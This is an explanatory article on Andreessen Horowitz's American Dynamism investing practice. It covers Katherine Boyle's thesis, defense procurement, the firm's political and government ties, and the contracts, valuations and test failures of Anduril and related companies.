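# American Dynamism: Andreessen Horowitz's national-interest investing and the defense-tech wing of the tech right

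## What is American Dynamism, and what does it argue?

American Dynamism is an investment practice at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. The name also refers to the argument behind the practice, that startups serving the national interest in defense, manufacturing, public safety, housing and other fields are the way to reverse American decline. Katherine Boyle, a general partner at the firm, coined the term and made the case for it in *Building American Dynamism* (January 2022). She has since become a leading figure of the tech right, the founders and investors who support Donald Trump's coalition and favor faster AI development. The headline of a 2025 New York Times profile, *The Tech Right Gets Its Own Phyllis Schlafly*, compares her to the activist who led the conservative campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment.

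### How venture capital works, and how the Pentagon buys

A venture capital firm raises money from pension funds, insurers, foundations and wealthy individuals, and buys shares in young companies that banks would consider too risky to lend to. The political theorist Elke Schwarz describes the usual terms in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025). The firm's partners take 2 to 3 percent of the portfolio's value each year as a fee, plus 20 to 30 percent of the gains. They have roughly ten to twelve years to cash out, by listing a company on the stock market or selling it to a larger one.

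Most of the companies disappoint, and about 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns. At that ratio, if a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies and wants to triple its money, six of them must return a total of $180 million, an average of thirty times the investment in each. If the fund wants five times its money, those six must return an average of fifty times.

The Pentagon's buying process is slower than a startup's fundraising cycle. A military service decides what it needs, Congress votes the money, and the contract usually goes to a prime, one of the few large, long-established contractors, such as Lockheed Martin or RTX (formerly Raytheon), that lead most major weapons programs. Every supplier wants a program of record, a purchase with its own continuing line in the defense budget, rather than a trial or research grant. In a16z's *David Ulevitch, Katherine Boyle,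 Ben & Marc*, a 2025 conversation among the firm's partners, Boyle estimated five years for decisions on what to buy and ten for production. Schwarz quotes two founders of the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, who say that most of the department took 18 to 24 months just to finalize a contract. Startups raise money every 12 to 18 months, so a company can run out of cash while the Pentagon is still finalizing a contract it wants to sign.

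Selling the startup to a prime rarely produces a venture-sized return either. Schwarz cites a rule of thumb that a software company might sell for ten or fifteen times the investment, and a defense company for one or two. Given the arithmetic above, the only remaining route to a venture-sized return is to win production contracts large enough to turn the startup into a big public company. This is why defense-startup investors talk so much about procurement.

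### What came before the essay

Boyle told Acquired's *Investing in American Dynamism (with Katherine Boyle)* (2022) that she wrote for the Style section of The Washington Post from 2010 to early 2014 and left because she was convinced the paper would fire her. After business school at Stanford, she became an investor, and at General Catalyst she backed the weapons startup Anduril early, when defense was deeply unpopular in San Francisco. She moved to a16z in late 2021. The encyclopedia entry *Katherine Boyle (venture capitalist)* cites a report by Margaux MacColl of The Information that a reason for the move was General Catalyst's refusal to invest in Flock Safety, a maker of license-plate cameras. Flock became one of Boyle's favorite examples.

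She traces the practice to "It's Time to Build", Andreessen's April 2020 essay, written during a US shortage of protective equipment for Covid. She had argued in The Washington Post in 2018 that startups were already taking over work that belonged to government.

Boyle also starts from a book she partly rejects, *The Decadent Society* (2020), in which the columnist Ross Douthat listed four marks of Western malaise: failing institutions, economic and technological stagnation, falling birth rates, and a culture that repeats itself. She agrees that institutions are failing, but thinks Douthat and other "stagnationists" made their major error on technology.

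### The argument of January 2022

The essay begins with declining trust in American institutions. The withdrawal from Afghanistan, after some $2 trillion of spending, damaged even the military, in which 69 percent of Americans had expressed confidence beforehand. Public schools and the medical establishment lost trust during the pandemic. Boyle argues that technology, meanwhile, was the only sector of the economy to keep growing through innovation for 25 years. When she wrote, the six most valuable American companies were all technology companies, whereas none of the top six had been in 1996. In 2020 Moderna's vaccine, Zoom and Amazon made up for what public bodies failed to do. She concludes that the "only way" to reverse stagnation is for technologists to build companies that support the national interest.

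That "only" is hard to justify, because the growth of technology companies does not show that government is beyond repair. Horowitz offered a mechanism a few months later in *Investing in American Dynamism, With Ben Horowitz and Katherine Boyle* (2022), a podcast episode from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. He said that organizations slow down as they age, and that the federal government, which was new at the time of the Manhattan Project, has grown old. In his view, it no longer needs to build things as long as it can buy them.

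This claim is more modest than Boyle's and fits her own examples better. She writes that policy in Washington is not what spurs American dynamism. But David Ulevitch, who has led the practice with her, later held up Operation Warp Speed as capitalism at its best because the government promised to distribute any vaccine that a company could make. A public buyer contributed to that success and to Silicon Valley's early growth, which Boyle readily says was funded by defense money.

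Boyle gives three reasons why American Dynamism emerged when it did. First, private capital had become plentiful enough to pay for expensive physical projects, and she holds that venture investors take risks and monitor results better than agencies do because their pay depends on it. Second, government had been short of talent since the 1970s, and young people who might once have joined an agency or a think tank were going to startups. Third, government was changing as a customer. Officials who used good software at home had tired of 20-year-old software at work, and the Defense Department had begun to worry that it could not compete without Silicon Valley.

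But if startups hire the people that agencies need, their success leaves government less able to judge what it is buying. The claim about the customer was as much a hope as an observation. More than four years later, CNAS (2026), a national-security think tank, still thought that venture capital would become a dependable part of the defense industry only if the Pentagon and Congress made commitments that would outlast a change of president.

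### Which companies qualify

When a16z announced Boyle's hiring in 2021, it used the phrase "American Dynamism" but left it largely undefined, as the firm admitted in a launch note preserved in OODA Loop's *Investing in American Dynamism*. In 2022 Boyle spoke of companies that sell to government, compete with it or operate under heavy regulation. The current definition, in a16z's *America is Building again*, covers companies that support the national interest and view government as "customer, competitor, or key stakeholder".

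Flock Safety shows how loose the link to government can be. Its founder, in Atlanta, wanted to solve crimes involving cars and sold cheap license-plate cameras to homeowners' associations before police chiefs began calling him. Hadrian, which builds automated machine shops, sells parts to aerospace and defense companies rather than to the state. Boyle includes it because those companies depend on machinists who are nearing retirement. Almost any regulated business could count government as a "key stakeholder," so which companies qualify depends mostly on the phrase "national interest," which the firm defines for itself.

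Boyle is more exact about what the category excludes. She uses "govtech" to mean software that makes the bureaucracy slightly more efficient, whereas she wants companies that attack the underlying problem. She dismisses ESG, the practice of judging investments by environmental, social and governance standards, as a framework that the United Nations and a group of banks handed down, with no founders behind it. Impact investing accepts different returns for the sake of a social goal and so needs a different pool of investors. She says American Dynamism companies must become very strong businesses, though often after a slow and alarming start; SpaceX, for example, destroyed three rockets before the fourth worked.

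### Her diagnosis of defense procurement

Later in 2022, the economics writer Noah Smith interviewed Boyle for Noahpinion (*Katherine Boyle, venture capitalist*) and suggested that the Pentagon needed more competition. She replied that startups were already competing and that the problem was the Pentagon as a buyer.

Her account starts with the mergers that followed the Cold War. Contractors feared budget cuts, regulators expected the mergers to save money, and by 1996 about half the industry's companies had merged or gone out of business. According to a report she cites, another 17,000 left the industry or were sold between 2001 and 2015. She says the surviving prime contractors spend little on research and would rather buy a company that holds contracts than one with good technology.

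Defense officials answered such complaints by pointing to the 2,500 technology companies they had funded through small-business innovation grants. Boyle called these grants "door prizes". She could not think of even 25 startups on their way to leading a category in defense, and she wanted the department to choose a few winners and give them production contracts and programs of record. She blamed the culture rather than the law, which already requires the department to prefer commercial technology. Procurement officers often know what soldiers need, she said, but nobody promotes them for working with a startup.

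The argument about careers is persuasive, and it explains why a rule favoring commercial products can have little effect. The scorn for small grants is less persuasive, because the grants may be useful to venture investors. According to the title of a 2017 piece by John Wu, linked from ITIF's podcast page, such a grant doubles an energy-technology company's chances of later raising venture capital. Boyle could accept that and still make her better point, that nothing comes after the grant.

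Picking winners is also riskier for a buyer than for an investor. A fund can survive the failure of most of its companies because a few successes cover the losses, but an army that awards a production contract to the wrong startup goes without the equipment. Nor was a16z a neutral adviser, since, as Boyle told ITIF, it owned shares in some of the likely winners.

### One trillion dollars against six

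In the essay's boldest piece of evidence, Boyle writes that venture-backed companies in the United States received roughly $1 trillion over two decades, while the War on Terror and the failed effort to rebuild Afghanistan cost $6 trillion. She attributes the difference in results to "incentives, not investment".

The figures rule out the idea that government fell behind for lack of money. But they don't prove her point, because the two sums paid for different things. Venture investors choose which problems to work on and can drop a failing company. A government at war faces an enemy trying to make it fail, and in Afghanistan it was also trying to build a state, which no venture fund has been asked to do. Investors also count a fund as a success if a few companies repay the losses on all the others, a standard that could make a war with a few successes and many disasters look acceptable.

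Boyle's own account of procurement also weakens the comparison. The primes are private companies with shareholders, so they already have a profit motive. But that motive leads them to supply what the Pentagon rewards, which she says is seldom new technology. The incentives that need fixing are therefore the Pentagon's, and sending more venture capital to its suppliers would not change them.

Returns to investors also don't measure benefit to the public. Boyle's essay cites Uber as an early example of a startup taking on government's work, by supplementing public transport. Schwarz uses Uber as a warning. It went public in 2019 at a value of $82.4 billion and lost billions until 2023. Its early backers could therefore grow rich from a business that had never made a profit, while, in her account, taxi drivers lost the chance of a fair wage. She leaves out what riders gained, which was surely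 a lot, but Uber's share price doesn't show whether the public benefited overall.

A fairer test would compare public and private efforts at the same task. The essay has one such comparison, in rockets, where private investment lowered launch costs while, Boyle says, government ignored the potential. But it would be rash to generalize from this case. A paper from the Institute for Security and Technology calls venture capital indispensable to American industrial strategy, yet urges the government to make hardware of national interest more attractive to investors. Ordinary venture incentives evidently don't lead investors to such hardware without help.

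### Who decides what the national interest is?

Critics have mostly attacked the motive behind American Dynamism. In a Project Syndicate column, the historian Quinn Slobodian (2024) observed that Andreessen's manifestos treat the state as an enemy although government business is his "bread and butter". In the Taipei Times (2024) version, he concluded that leading techno-libertarians oppose the state only when it is not enriching them. The journalist Gil Duran told The New York Times that American Dynamism "cloaks itself as a moral crusade". In his newsletter, *Andreessen VC Pushes ‘American Dynamism’ Agenda*, he pointed out that Boyle had called government an enemy of the family while investing in weapons to sell to it.

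Hypocrisy is not the most damaging charge, since a person can think government builds poorly and still want it as a customer, which is roughly Horowitz's position. *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell in Programmable Mutter, quotes Andreessen admitting self-interest when he speaks up for startups, and warns against treating the patriotic language as mere cynicism. One reader replied that the talk of defense began "right on cue" when cheap money dried up in late 2022, but Boyle had backed Anduril years before and published her essay in January of that year.

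A harder objection is that investors may sincerely want to serve the country and still notice only those national problems that could return thirty times their money. The choice of sectors partly supports this. Boyle's essay names housing and education alongside national security and public safety, but by 2025 Emma Green, in The New Yorker, found the portfolio "heavily indexed toward defense and space", and Axios (2026) listed aerospace, energy, defense and supply chains as the targets of the practice's second fund. Schwarz goes further and argues that venture firms reshape what the military thinks it needs until it matches what they have to sell. The war in Ukraine complicates that view, because it raised demand for cheap drones without any help from investors.

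Boyle answers that returns are the whole point. In *How to Win the Fight for America*, Boyle (2023) denied that the practice was a marketing gimmick and described the firm's business as "value creation", by which she meant bets on things that get very big, very fast. This is a good reply to anyone who suspects a charity or a slogan, because companies that must earn ordinary venture returns need paying customers, which rules out many ventures with little beyond patriotic appeal. But it nearly concedes the objection about selection, because the need for venture returns also rules out everything useful that cannot grow fast. On the ITIF podcast, Boyle illustrated American decline with a public restroom in San Francisco that took 20 years to reopen, a project no venture fund would back.

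Ulevitch has suggested instead that the customer decides. He told Semafor, in *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind*, that some jurisdictions will accept license-plate readers in exchange for less crime. That leaves the choice with public officials, where it arguably belongs, though homeowners' associations had put up Flock's cameras before any police chief asked for them.

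## How does the practice use money, events and government ties?

a16z works hard to bring its companies to the attention of public officials, even if those officials make the final choice. It raises money under the American Dynamism name, holds a yearly summit in Washington and hires former officials. Its founders also backed the president whose administration now buys from its companies.

### The funds

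In April 2024, Horowitz (2024) announced $600 million for American Dynamism in *New Funds, New Era*, out of $7.2 billion for the whole firm. Another $1.176 billion followed in January 2026, out of just over $15 billion for the firm. Horowitz (2026) wrote in *Why Are We Here?* that the $15 billion was more than 18 percent of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025. The two American Dynamism sums add up to $1.776 billion, the figure Semafor gives for "the fund". The digits match the year of the Declaration of Independence, and the odd size of the second sum suggests someone at the firm chose it for that reason.

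The practice's funding nearly doubled between the 2024 and 2026 announcements, but its share of the firm's new money went from about 8.3 percent to 7.8 percent. The comparison is rough because the 2026 total includes strategies that the 2024 total left out. The growth fund, which buys into companies after their early years, received $3.75 billion and then $6.75 billion, about six times as much as the practice each time. It also backs the larger American Dynamism companies, so a16z can invest more in them than the practice's own funds hold.

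The firm's own dating is a little confusing. a16z's *American Dynamism Summit 2026* (2026) dates "Fund I" to four years earlier, before the full-scale war in Ukraine and two years before the $600 million announcement. Some of the best-known holdings are older than either date. The firm led an early funding round for the drone maker Skydio in 2016 and first invested in Anduril in 2019. This matters when judging the thesis by the firm's returns, because a16z made some of these bets before it had the thesis.

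The new $1.176 billion is still expected to earn ordinary venture returns. To triple it, the practice must return about $3.5 billion. If a16z still owned 10% of each company when it sold its shares, the companies would have to be worth a combined $35 billion. Defense startups need big government contracts to reach such valuations, so the firm has a strong reason to look after its companies' relations with Washington.

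In August 2026 a16z added the $1.1 billion Machine Age Fund, which will invest only in hardware, according to The Next Web's *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*. It covers the equipment AI runs on, including chips, memory and networking, as well as complete systems such as data centers, robots and home appliances. The fund is separate from American Dynamism, but the people and companies overlap. Ulevitch was one of the five partners who launched the fund, and a16z says that he and his colleague Erin Price-Wright lead many of the firm's hardware and manufacturing investments through American Dynamism. The firm also cites Anduril and Skydio as proof of its experience with hardware.

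a16z chooses companies for the Machine Age Fund by what they make, and for American Dynamism by whether they serve the national interest. A maker of robots for American factories could presumably qualify for both. Adding the fund's $1.1 billion to the practice's total would be wrong, though a16z describes the fund's purpose in much the same language, calling the AI buildout a "social and national imperative".

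### Who runs the practice

Ulevitch, Boyle and Price-Wright led the practice through most of its growth. Ulevitch founded the internet security company OpenDNS and sold it to Cisco for $635 million in 2015. He led a16z's investments in Anduril, Flock Safety and Skydio, according to a16z's *David Ulevitch*. Price-Wright joined in April 2024 after spending most of her career at the data-analysis company Palantir, where she rose from an engineer working with customers to head of product for its analytics and machine-learning platform. When she joined, Ulevitch and Boyle (2024) argued in *Erin Price-Wright* that AI was about to transform factories and supply chains. Price-Wright's investments, listed in a16z's *Erin Price-Wright*, lean toward energy and minerals.

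Connor Love, a West Point graduate and former Army captain, became a general partner in July 2026 after six years in venture capital. In 2019 he had given up a place at business school to deploy to northern Iraq. Announcing the appointment in *Connor Love*, Ulevitch (2026) wrote that serving the country and earning extraordinary returns "are not in tension". This is the firm's standard but still unproven answer to the worry that investors see only the national problems that are profitable to solve.

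### Bringing founders and buyers together

The American Dynamism Summit gathers founders, investors and policymakers in Washington each year, including members of Congress and Defense Department officials. Speakers at the fourth summit, in March 2026, included Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Michael was also acting director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Many of the founders on stage were veterans or had worked at SpaceX, Palantir, Anduril or Tesla. *The Dual-Use Founder* (Jordan, Doyle et al., 2025) discusses the move from military service to running a defense startup.

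a16z is open about the purpose. It calls itself a "bridge between Silicon Valley and Washington D.C." and says its team connects capital, policy and procurement. It promises to champion "pro-innovation policy" and to make introductions that put technology into the hands of soldiers and first responders. For a startup that could run out of money while the Pentagon finalizes a contract, an introduction to the right official may be worth more than another investor.

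A conversation from early 2024 shows how such an introduction can happen. In a16z's *The Next Generation of Leadership with Governor Wes Moore* (2024), Horowitz interviewed Maryland's Democratic governor on the summit stage about topics including military recruitment, prisons and schools. When Horowitz asked what a governor could do to foster innovation, Moore listed the state's attractions, including the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. He said he wanted defense-tech companies in Maryland and that no company should wait three years for permits. Horowitz replied that this was good to know and added, "I've got some companies." Nothing in the exchange is improper, since governors routinely court employers. But few founders hear such an offer in person, and a16z chooses who attends the summit.

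a16z does similar work between summits. Its podcasts and videos have paired John Doyle, founder of the mobile-network startup Cape, with the Navy's chief technology officer, and the head of Chariot Defense with the Army's. Chris Power of Hadrian, whose machine shops already supply the defense industry, appeared at the opening of the company's fourth factory with the admiral who oversees the Pentagon's submarine programs. The practice also publishes a primer on selling to the Defense Department, which it updated in April 2026.

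The American Dynamism 50 lists publicize startups. One edition covered "companies shaping the fight of the future", another covered startups rebuilding American industry, and a third named 50 AI companies advancing the national interest. a16z does not appear to explain how it ranks candidates within these themes. a16z's *The Founder to Investor Journey* credits the defense edition to Boyle, Ulevitch, Price-Wright and their colleague Ryan McEntush. The people who choose companies for the list therefore also decide which companies to invest in, so a place on it should carry about as much weight as an investor's recommendation.

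The engineering fellowship addresses a staff shortage. The encyclopedia entry *Andreessen Horowitz* describes it as a 12-month program, begun in 2024, to recruit and train technologists. Price-Wright runs it, and its aim, according to the Milken Institute's *Erin Price-Wright*, is to get top technical talent excited about the field. Boyle had complained in her essay that government was losing such people to startups. The fellowship will probably speed up that loss, whether or not it helps the companies.

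a16z has also formed a partnership with Booz Allen, a large contractor that supplies consultants and software to federal agencies. In Booz Allen's *Infrastructure to Impact*, the contractor interviewed Raghu Raghuram, an a16z managing partner who works on AI, defense tech and American Dynamism. The attraction for a startup is easy to see. An established contractor already has contracts and staff with security clearances, so a young company can reach an agency as its supplier instead of waiting years for a contract of its own. It is a practical arrangement, though an awkward one for a thesis that blames established contractors for much of what is wrong with procurement.

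The firm also hires people who know the buyers. General Bryan Fenton, who led US Special Operations Command, became a special advisor to the practice in May 2026. Ulevitch (2026) wrote in *Welcome General (R) Bryan P. Fenton* that Fenton understood how decisions are made and would help founders with "the realities of government adoption." Federal law bars four-star officers from lobbying the Pentagon for two years after they retire, but it allows them to explain to companies how the Pentagon works.

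Foreign governments also matter to a16z. Anne Neuberger joined in June 2026 to lead global affairs, focusing initially on the firm's growth-stage companies. Horowitz said that a16z needed relationships with governments and that nobody at the firm had them at Neuberger's level. Axios' *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs* (2026) also points to the growing influence of sovereign wealth funds, which invest states' money in venture funds and alongside them. a16z argues that allies benefit when America builds. That may usually be true, but a firm that sells to several governments will sometimes have to choose between a foreign customer and what it considers the American interest.

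### Little Tech and the turn to Trump

In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, or "Little Tech", in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They described American technology supremacy as a "first class political issue on par with any other" and promised to support politicians of any party who helped startups. Less than two weeks later, they said on their podcast that they would back Trump. They cited the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and AI and its proposal to tax some investors on unrealized gains, such as increases in the value of shares they had not yet sold. Both then donated to the campaign effort.

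Defense procurement was not the main reason they gave for the endorsement, so it should not be read as a bid for weapons contracts. Still, the "Little Tech" agenda fits American Dynamism closely. Its aim is for government to regulate young companies less, and the practice wants government to buy more from them. The word "little" suits a startup with ten engineers but not Anduril or SpaceX, which also gain from friendly policy.

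When Horowitz announced the 2026 funds, he wrote that America would probably lose its technological lead if the firm failed to push national policy "in the right direction". In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a critical survey by the watchdog group The Midas Project, Johnston (2026) reports that a16z is spending tens of millions of dollars on AI policy. The firm helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Johnston also credits the firm with successfully pushing for an executive order against state AI laws.

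People have moved between these companies and the administration in both directions. Free Agency's *Coinbase CMO Joins OpenAI, Sriram Krishnan Leaves a16z, Wordware Announces 30M Seed* noted Krishnan's departure from the firm. He became a senior White House adviser on AI and, soon after that job ended, appeared on one of a16z's shows to discuss open-source AI. Scott Kupor, a longtime a16z partner, took charge of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service. Michael Obadal went from Anduril to the second-highest civilian job in the Army. Greg Barbaccia, a former Palantir executive who became the federal government's chief information officer in 2025, has since joined a16z as an adviser to the American Dynamism and growth practices.

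Other ties are financial or cultural. Donald Trump Jr. has a stake in Anduril through 1789 Capital, the venture firm where he is a partner, so the president's family stands to gain if the Pentagon buys from the company. Fortune reported that a16z hired Daniel Penny in February 2025, and he is now an investing partner in the practice. Penny, a former Marine, had choked a man to death on the New York subway and been acquitted by a jury, and many conservatives had taken up his cause.

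### Is it bipartisan?

The summit is officially non-partisan, and the claim has some support. Besides Moore, it has worked with Kathleen Hicks, who was deputy secretary of defense under Joe Biden. In October 2024 Horowitz, who had already endorsed Trump, told staff that he would also donate in support of Kamala Harris, a friend of more than ten years. The AI super PAC backs candidates from both parties.

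But Moore held office when he spoke, and so did the Trump appointees who spoke in 2026. Any company that sells to government wants to know whoever is in power, so these invitations are weak evidence of the firm's politics. Neuberger's hiring is better evidence, because she had been a senior national security official in the Biden White House and a16z gave her a prominent job when her party was out of power.

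On balance, the practice is willing to work with both parties, but its founders have taken a side in presidential politics. This could become a commercial problem, because weapons programs outlast presidents and a future Democratic administration might scrutinize companies whose investors helped elect Trump. That administration might also still want the drones, as Biden's Pentagon did.

### Advising the Pentagon while investing in its suppliers

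In June 2026, Andreessen joined the Defense Policy Board, a group of outsiders who advise the secretary of defense on strategy. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, received a Pentagon appointment that autumn. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, holds a commission in the Army. Critics object that such people can shape what the military thinks it needs while they or companies they invest in prepare to sell it.

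Outside members of advisory boards usually serve as "special government employees", who may work for the government for up to 130 days a year. A criminal statute forbids them to take part in a "particular matter" that would affect their own financial interests or their employer's. The ban covers advice on whether to give Anduril a contract and can cover a matter that concerns a narrow group of companies, but it does not cover broad policy.

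That leaves a large gap for an investor. A board member could urge the Pentagon to spend less on crewed aircraft and more on cheap drones. The advice names no company and may count as broad policy, yet it could raise the value of every drone maker in the member's portfolio. Even where the statute applies, the official who appointed the member can waive it by certifying that the need for the member's services outweighs the possible conflict.

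Disclosure does little to close the gap. Most special government employees file confidential financial reports, which ethics officials can read but the public cannot. Advisory committees must in principle meet in public, but the Defense Policy Board usually meets in private because it handles classified material. The problem is much older than a16z's interest in defense. Richard Perle resigned as the board's chairman in 2003 after press reports about his business dealings, but stayed on as a member.

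Defenders of these appointments argue that the Pentagon needs advisers who understand the technology, and that most people who understand it work for the companies that make it or own shares in them. Excluding them would leave the department with retired officers and former executives of the prime contractors, who have loyalties of their own. A strict recusal rule, under which members sit out any discussion that touches their investments, would not work well either, because a partner in a firm with hundreds of holdings might miss so many discussions that the appointment became pointless.

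This is a good argument for asking Andreessen's opinion, but a weaker one for letting him give it in private without disclosing his interests, since the Pentagon could hear the same advice in public testimony. The department would lose little expertise by publishing board members' holdings and the general subject of their advice, though doing so might deter a few candidates. a16z already posts a list of its investments and updates it monthly, but it leaves out any company that has not given permission to be named, so outsiders cannot fully compare a partner's advice with the firm's portfolio.

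## How have Anduril, Palantir and similar companies done?

Among the weapons startups a16z has backed, Anduril has come closest to what Boyle wanted, a new company that wins production contracts and competes with the prime contractors. But its sales are still a small fraction of theirs, and the Pentagon spends less than 1 percent of its contract money on the leading defense-tech companies combined.

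### How Anduril works

Palmer Luckey, who had founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, started Anduril in 2017 with four others, three of them from Palantir. a16z invested two years later, before it had named its thesis American Dynamism.

The Pentagon usually awards a contract first and then pays for development, often by covering the contractor's costs and adding a fee. A contractor on those terms loses little if the work runs over budget. Anduril instead builds the product before the government awards a contract and takes the risk itself, according to *Anduril explained* (StartupWiki, 2026). Investors pay for the development, and the military can then decide whether to buy the finished product.

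A fixed price also puts the production risk on the company, so Anduril keeps the difference if it builds something for less than the agreed price and takes the loss if it costs more. In *A turning point at the Pentagon* (Mathews 2026), Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, says this was the goal, because it holds companies accountable. Mathews also gives the standard warning, which is that Boeing agreed to a fixed-price contract of less than $5 billion for the KC-46 tanker aircraft and absorbed more than $7 billion in losses. Boeing had other businesses to fall back on, but a loss of that size would be more than three times Anduril's 2025 revenue.

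The difference between Anduril and the primes is large but not absolute. The primes sometimes work at fixed prices too, as the Boeing case shows, and Anduril accepts government development money for some projects, including an uncrewed fighter for the Air Force.

Most of Anduril's products connect to Lattice, its software for combining sensor data and directing machines. Suppose a small drone approaches a base. A radar detects something moving, and Lattice turns a camera toward it, combines the two signals into one object on the operator's map, and labels the object a drone. The operator can then send an interceptor from the same screen. Because Lattice automates most of the monitoring, one person can supervise many sensors and aircraft.

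Lattice also helps Anduril sell its other products, because each new sensor or drone makes the software more useful to customers who already have it. Those customers may later find it hard to switch to another supplier, which is a common complaint about the primes.

### Revenue, contracts and a $90 billion price

Anduril doubled its revenue to $2.2 billion in 2025 and nearly doubled its workforce, according to Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round*. In May 2026 it raised $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier and about 28 times its 2025 revenue. Lockheed Martin sells about $75 billion a year and was worth $130 billion in July, less than twice its revenue. At Lockheed's ratio, Anduril would need about $35 billion in revenue to be worth $61 billion, so its sales would have to double four more times. Investors are betting on that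 kind of growth, or on profit margins closer to a software company's.

Anduril looks like an excellent investment for a16z so far. The company was worth around $1 billion when the firm first invested, and its value has since risen roughly sixtyfold, though later share issues have diluted the early investors. But these gains are unrealized, and a16z helped set the latest price by leading the May round with Thrive Capital.

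*Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) reported in July that the company was discussing another round. Under one proposal, investors would commit in advance to a second stage at a higher price. Anduril said it had made no decisions, and it does not appear to have closed such a round. Instead, in October, it let current and former employees sell up to $1.3 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $90 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). Buyers were willing to pay about 41 times 2025 revenue, but the sale brought Anduril no new money.

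In March 2026 the Army signed an agreement with Anduril that has a ceiling of $20 billion over five to ten years. Much of the agreement consolidates 120 to 130 existing orders under one contract, which also makes new orders quicker to place. The Army has no obligation to spend the full $20 billion, and its first new order was for $87 million, less than half a percent of the maximum. Even if the Army spent all of it over ten years, Anduril would receive an average of $2 billion a year, slightly less than its total revenue in 2025. That would be a good contract for a company of its size, but it would not support a $61 billion valuation by itself.

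In October 2026 the Navy awarded Anduril up to $2.9 billion to make submarine parts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anduril to build $3.7bn Baltimore shipyard for Navy submarine parts*, puts the cost of the new yard at $800 million more than the full award, so Anduril will presumably contribute some of its own money. The Navy is still paying for capacity that does not yet exist rather than for a finished product.

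The award came days after Luckey's Pentagon appointment. The Pentagon said there was "really nothing to see here," and Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told CNBC that the company wins contracts on the merits. The timing proves little, since the Navy must have been negotiating a deal of this size for some time.

The missile agreements of May 2026 are closer to what Boyle had asked for. The war with Iran had depleted stockpiles, and the Pentagon made multiyear agreements with Anduril, Castelion and several other companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon wants to buy 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles over three years, starting in 2027. It plans to buy at least 500 of Castelion's hypersonic missiles a year, and possibly 12,000 over five years if the missile passes its tests. A guaranteed minimum helps a startup far more than a high ceiling, because the company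 can borrow against it to build a factory. The companies have yet to show that they can make missiles at this rate.

### Failures in tests and in Ukraine

In November 2025 Reuters and The Wall Street Journal reported a series of failures in Anduril's systems. Two of its Altius drones crashed that month during Air Force tests in Florida, one of them after falling 8,000 feet. On the same day, DroneXL (2025) noted, the Pentagon announced a $50 million contract to buy more. In August a mechanical fault damaged the engine of the company's uncrewed fighter, the Fury, before a planned flight. In a Navy exercise in May, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice went idle because they did not follow their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

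The boats' failure is probably the most worrying of these cases, because Anduril's business depends on running many machines with the same software, and a fault in that software can stop all of them at once. The boats stopped because they had gone into a fail-safe mode, which is safer than carrying on without responding to commands but would be little use in a battle.

The Wall Street Journal took the headline of *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) from Anduril's defense. A company that tests early and often will crash many drones, and a list of crashes doesn't give a failure rate without the number of successful flights. This defense is reasonable for prototypes but less convincing for the Altius, which the Pentagon was already ordering in quantity. It also fits poorly with a business model that promises finished products.

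It is weaker still for Ukraine, where soldiers were using the drones in combat. The Ukrainian security service stopped flying the Altius in 2024 because Russian jamming cut the drone's communications and it missed its targets, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Ukrainian troops had similar trouble with the Ghost, a reconnaissance drone. Anduril says its drones have struck a significant number of Russian targets.

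Reuters found that Western drone makers in general, not only Anduril, had made little difference on the Ukrainian battlefield. The Ronald Reagan Institute's *NSIB Report Card* (2026), a yearly assessment of American defense innovation, puts the frontline effectiveness of US drones at 10 percent, compared with 90 percent for Ukrainian drones that cost between 16 and 160 times less. Even if those figures are rough, they suggest that venture-backed American companies have not yet matched wartime Ukrainian workshops on price or resistance to jamming.

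Anduril leads a team, including Palantir, that is building Next Generation Command and Control, a battlefield network that lets units share data and orders. Anduril boasted of a working prototype eight weeks after winning the contract, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. An internal Army memo later described "fundamental security" problems and said the Army should treat the network as "very high risk." Its author warned that the Army could not control who saw which data or check that the software was secure.

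Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version (Stone 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*). Palantir's shares fell more than 7 percent. The Army's chief information officer backed the companies and said the Army had worked with the developer to reduce the risks (Collins 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). Moving fast probably did make the system somewhat less secure at first, but the review caught the flaws in a prototype, before soldiers depended on it in a war.

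The Army still kept Anduril in charge of one division's network while Lockheed led a competing version at another, and in June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for the whole system, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The Fury drone later flew autonomously, and in June the Air Force awarded Anduril a major contract for it, according to Costelloe (2026), in *Anduril, Mach Win Key Military Drone Contracts*. Anduril also delivered on its first foreign program of record, for the Australian navy. These results are good evidence that the company can fix problems and satisfy buyers, but weaker evidence of how its products perform in combat. Anduril has not yet had a comparable public success to counter the complaints from Ukraine.

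### Palantir's different link

Palantir is a model for American Dynamism, but a16z does not appear to have held a stake in it. Boyle cited the company as an example in her essay, its former employees have started many defense companies, and its executives appear at a16z events and on the firm's podcasts. Palantir's success therefore supports the thesis but does not count toward a16z's investment record.

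Palantir, founded in 2003, sells software that joins an organization's separate databases so people can search and analyze them together. Its early money came from Peter Thiel, a co-founder, and In-Q-Tel, a venture fund the CIA helped set up. It took 17 years to go public, longer than the ten to twelve years in which a venture fund normally has to cash out.

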